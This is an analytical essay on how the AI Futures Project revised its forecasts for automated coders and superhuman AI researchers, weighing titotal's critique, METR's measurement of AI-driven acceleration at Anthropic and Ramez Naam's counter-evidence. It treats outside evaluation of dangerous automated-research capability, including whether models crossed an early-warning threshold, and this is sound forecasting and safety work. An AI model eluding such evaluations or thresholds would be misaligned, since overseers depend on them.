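
Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. In their scenario, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and is superintelligent by the end of that year. They chose 2027 because it was the year they thought most likely, though Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was some years later.

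The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times since then, and it has also changed the milestone it reports most prominently. The group expects three relevant milestones in the following order. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human programmers. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which arrives when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The third is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

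| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 model | Automated Coder | median late 2029 | median early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | median mid-2028 | median mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | median November 2027 | median January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | median about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |
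| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 (range across authors) | 35–65% before 2028 (range across authors) |

Between the August and November forecasts, Kokotajlo's date for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved about a year earlier, and Lifland's moved by about three years. A reader who compared Kokotajlo's August date for the Automated Coder with his November date for the Superhuman AI Researcher would miss his change, because both dates are 2027.

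### titotal's critique and the wrong graph

The scenario came with a model of when AI would be able to replace programmers. In June 2025 a critic who writes under the name titotal attacked it in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Much of the argument concerned a curve for the growth of time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete. On this curve each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, then all the doublings together, however many there are, take

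D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, whatever its initial length. This makes the forecast strangely insensitive to what AI can do today. If the first doubling takes five months, going from 15-minute tasks to tasks of a working month takes about 31 months. Starting from 15-second tasks, which are one-sixtieth as long, takes about 40 months. Under steady exponential growth, the weaker start would add about 30 months instead of nine. titotal objected that the forecasters had little evidence for such a curve, and that it fitted the history of AI progress badly.

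Lifland conceded and corrected several errors but defended the idea of accelerating growth. He argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks may take fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks, and that an AI that could match people on tasks of any length would have no finite horizon. These are reasons to expect some acceleration, but they don't show that each doubling should be 10% quicker than the last. By August 2026 the group itself listed disagreement about the shape of the growth curve among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons.

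titotal also pointed out that a graph the group had shared did not match its model. The mistake affects how well the forecast appears to have done. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared METR's measurements with both curves. At 80% reliability, coding horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model that reaches the milestone on the scenario's schedule. So the same measurements put AI a third behind schedule or slightly ahead of it.

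The authors reported both figures, and readers can fairly hold them to the one they published. But the graph's failure is weak evidence about the reasoning behind the forecast, because that reasoning did not produce the curve.

### The delay that newspapers reported in January 2026

In December 2025 the group replaced its old model with the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI speeds up AI research. The new model gave later dates for automated coding, mainly because it used lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Newspapers covered the change in January. The Guardian, for instance, reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline and now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027.

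Kokotajlo had moved his dates later, but the scenario's date for automated coding was still a year away, so the newspapers were reporting a revision rather than a missed date. Their comparison also exaggerated the revision by setting the most likely year in a scenario against the median of a distribution. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029.

By November 2025 Kokotajlo was giving "around 2030" for AGI, about two years later than his median in April. Waiting can't have caused most of that change, because with a rising hazard rate, seven months without AGI should move the median by less than seven months. The rest came from a change of mind, which is fair to report but is evidence about the forecasters' beliefs rather than about missed AI milestones.

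### Scoring the pace of the scenario

The first real test came in February, when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They gave each quantitative prediction a pace multiplier, which was 1 if events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in April 2025, and in the scenario a leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months, until October, so the multiplier was about a third.

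AI 2027 predicted that the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue, however, was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at roughly 65%. They grouped the predictions into categories and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. They preferred this to averaging the individual predictions, which gave higher figures, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Such a gap can arise when categories differ in size. For example, if one category holds ten predictions that are all on pace and another holds a single prediction at 30%, the average over predictions is 94% and the average over categories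 is 65%.

In the scenario, the climb from automated coding to superintelligence runs from the start of 2027 to the end of that year, or from 21 to 33 months after April 2025. Dividing those figures by the pace multiplier of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the climb would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors' model put it later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

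In July they raised the 65% to about 75% as more data came in, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%. At 75%, the same division puts the climb between August 2027 and the end of 2028, so a change of ten percentage points moves the end date by half a year. The multiplier averages unlike things, such as a company's market value and the skill of its software, and only some of them bear directly on whether AI can do research. It is a good summary of whether the scenario's details are coming true, but a weak basis for a new date.

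### Two revisions towards earlier dates

While a milestone has not arrived, the passage of time alone can only move a forecast's median later, so moving it earlier requires new evidence. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained why their forecasts had moved earlier. They had switched to the revised series of time horizons that METR (2026) published in January and added results from three new models. They had also shortened their estimate of how long the 80% horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

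Kokotajlo also lowered the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This threefold cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. His median moved by about a year and a half in all, so if growth is steady, roughly a third of the move came from his impression of one model. The rest is easier for outsiders to check. That same month, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

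By August the group had two more ways of dating the Automated Coder, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up their programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred the second. Its simplest version has three inputs: the speed-up today (u), the speed-up that an Automated Coder would give (U), and the time (d) in which the speed-up minus one doubles. The wait is then

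d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a 2x speed-up from AI today, a 20x speed-up at the milestone, and five months for each doubling of the gain above 1x. Reaching the milestone therefore takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. That date depends heavily on today's speed-up, which nobody knows well. A METR study had found 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought that was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported 4x. With the other inputs unchanged, 1.2x gives May 2029 and 4x gives September 2027.

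The three methods gave nearly the same date. The authors found this somewhat encouraging, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the results don't independently confirm each other. They described their overall timelines as only slightly shorter than in April, although Kokotajlo's median had moved from mid-2028 to November 2027. They also stated that the forecasts assume AI companies go as fast as they technically can.

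### What METR measured at Anthropic

The largest revision followed METR's report of 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a summary of the report, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay them for the work.

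The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier figure was 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's was higher because it included models the company had not released. People outside the company would therefore not have seen part of the speedup.

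The interval covers only the uncertainty within one method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models, either because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. METR settled on about 2 and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

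METR guesses that perhaps 80% of this was due to AI, partly because it was confident that another possible cause, faster growth in training compute, had not occurred. Interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling due to AI. But Infobae notes that METR regarded the Slack polls behind the twelvefold productivity figure as very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little effort.

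METR listed reasons it might be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and may exaggerate progress on others. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen again, and automating more research could speed up progress further. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but it was not confident in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

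Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports disagreement within METR's team. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made the work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR said was ideal.

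### From METR's estimate to a date in 2027

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's figures imply AI had sped up overall progress 1.7-fold. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, splitting the gain additively gives a speed-up of 1.8x from AI, and splitting it multiplicatively gives 2^0.8, or 1.74x. In the scenario, AI does not have this much effect until five months later, in about April 2027. On this measure, events had covered 24 months of the scenario in 19, about 1.3 times the scenario's pace, though the average over all measures had been below 1 in August.

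Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the group's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November. At a 5% threshold, the observed speed-up practically refutes the forecast as too slow. The group had published its distribution beforehand, so the probability was already fixed, although nobody had chosen 1.7x as a test.

But nobody observed 1.7x directly. METR's low figure of 1.3 would imply about 1.2x due to AI, and its 1.4 for all developers' models would imply about 1.3x. Someone who fully trusted the August model should therefore have doubted the measurement as well as the model. At a prior of 4%, the odds against a speed-up of 1.7x or more are 24 to 1. To bring the probability to 50%, METR's report would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up was that large as if it was smaller. With so wide a range, the report can hardly be such strong evidence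 on its own. The update makes sense only for someone who already doubted the model, as the authors did. They also had other evidence, though they called METR's report the biggest single source.

They then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | median February 2027 |
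| Recent growth in research taste (judgement about which experiments to run), extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The first row gives the earliest date because automation speeds up further progress in its model. The date becomes later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, which excludes many of the fastest runs. The other rows mostly extend trends, and several rely on data from Anthropic, so those will all be wrong if that company's last year was unusual.

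In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI blog, argued that anyone who needed a large update had made an earlier mistake, because the companies had been describing this acceleration for months. He has a point about people who had ignored those statements, but companies have reasons to exaggerate, and an outside team with access to the data can tell the public whether they did. In a later post, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warned that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift the predicted dates a lot.

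### Naam's evidence from real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam disputes the forecasts using data published by OpenAI and Google on how often their systems complete real research tasks of different lengths. By his reading, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for impossible requests and faulty tools.

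Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times longer for OpenAI, at about nine hours, and 41 times longer for Google. The original *AI 2027* figures are more than 100 times too long. Naam grants that some gap was expected, because someone who knows a project may be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. *AI 2027* had also allowed for a gap.

A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it seems to, because five doublings at four months each would close it in 20 months. Allowing a factor of ten for expertise would leave a gap of about 3.3-fold, which would take about seven months to close. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because the task length at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or the benchmark trend predicts. If so, the forecasters have been extending a trend that doesn't hold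 for real work.

The figures could understate progress if staff hand over harder tasks as the systems improve. The success rate for tasks of a given length might then stay flat even as AI took on more of the work. OpenAI also changed its method between September and November, though the new version covers more months. Both points are reasons to want the success rate on a fixed set of tasks, though neither shows that Naam is wrong.

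His evidence is also compatible with METR's estimate. At Anthropic, AI still helps mainly as an assistant. Even if it reliably handles only short tasks, it can double a laboratory's pace by handling thousands of them a day. The disagreement is over what happens next, because a Superhuman AI Researcher has to replace the people who now choose the tasks, check the results and recover from the failures. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Training compute did not speed up, but their explanation could still hold if the extra money went on staff and experiments. If it does hold, the 80% is too high and the speed-up due to AI is below 1.7x.

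### Learning or rescue

By Lakatos's test, a revision should lead to new predictions that can fail, and the December 2025 revision did. It moved the dates later by assuming that AI would speed up research only modestly before it could automate coding. Under the same model, a speed-up of 1.7x by November 2026 had almost no chance. If METR is right, that prediction failed within a year. The forecasters said their model had been wrong and looked for the faulty part, but reached no firm conclusion.

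The group's revisions look like learning. It moved its dates later when its assumptions changed and earlier when measurements came in above its expectations, and it published the old figures beside the new. Someone trying to save a forecast from missed dates would usually move it later and keep the reasons vague. The least convincing revision is Kokotajlo's lower requirement for the Automated Coder, because it made his date earlier without adding a prediction that could fail.

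The size of the revisions is another check on the forecasts. Lifland's August forecast gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030, which implies a little under 20% by the end of 2027. The Superhuman AI Researcher comes later, so he must have given it a lower chance. By November he thought it more likely than not in 2027, so his probability had risen at least 2.5-fold. A coherent forecaster should give a rise that large at most a 40% chance beforehand. One such jump is not a problem, particularly after news that the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance. If the group's dates shift by years after every major report, its distributions have been too narrow.

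### What could settle it by the end of 2028

Lifland's August forecast gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070, so at a 10% threshold, its absence could not refute the forecast before then. Kokotajlo's forecast reached the same threshold in April 2030. In November both men committed to something that people can check much sooner, unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

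If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, that will be only limited evidence against the group's view. The group said "likely", and if that means 60%, the miss lowers the odds on its view by at most a factor of 2.5. The evidence would be much stronger if there were also no Automated Coder and AI were still speeding up overall progress by less than 2x. Nearly all the group's methods assume that the speed-up or the automation behind it keeps growing, so a year without such growth would undermine the methods as well as the date.

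The task lengths at OpenAI offer a test of Naam's side that doesn't depend on how a researcher is defined. If the October 2026 length of 16 minutes doubled every four months, it would reach about three hours by the end of 2027 and 24 hours by the end of 2028. If it doubled once a year, it would reach about 36 minutes by the end of 2027 and a little over an hour by the end of 2028.

| By | Observation, with no deliberate slowdown | Counts against |
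|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | No Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project, slightly |
| End of 2027 | No Automated Coder, and AI's speed-up of overall progress below 2x | AI Futures Project, strongly |
| End of 2027 | Real tasks of three hours or more at 80% success | Naam |
| End of 2027 | A Superhuman AI Researcher at any leading company | Naam, strongly; Mowshowitz, slightly |
| End of 2028 | No Superhuman AI Researcher | AI Futures Project, strongly; Mowshowitz, moderately |
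| End of 2028 | Real tasks still near one hour at 80% success, with people directing the research | AI Futures Project, strongly |

By the end of 2028, the date from even the slowest method in the November update will be about six months past. Mowshowitz has said he would find it surprising but not shocking to see nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by then. The November update has no equivalent statement with a number attached, and one would be worth having before 2027 begins.

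Both sides could turn out to be partly wrong. A company might prefer its automated researchers to human ones even if each attempt at a long task still failed more often than not, because it could run thousands of attempts and keep the best. The group would then have been right about the milestone, and Naam would have been right about the success rates but wrong to conclude from them that the milestone was far off. If AI can reliably complete only short tasks at the end of 2027, that is therefore weaker evidence against the forecast than if people are also still directing the research. An outside evaluator such as METR would have to establish whether they are, and this may be difficult even with access to the company's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had such access but could not say for certain whether models from July,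 four months earlier, had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research, though it judged this plausible.
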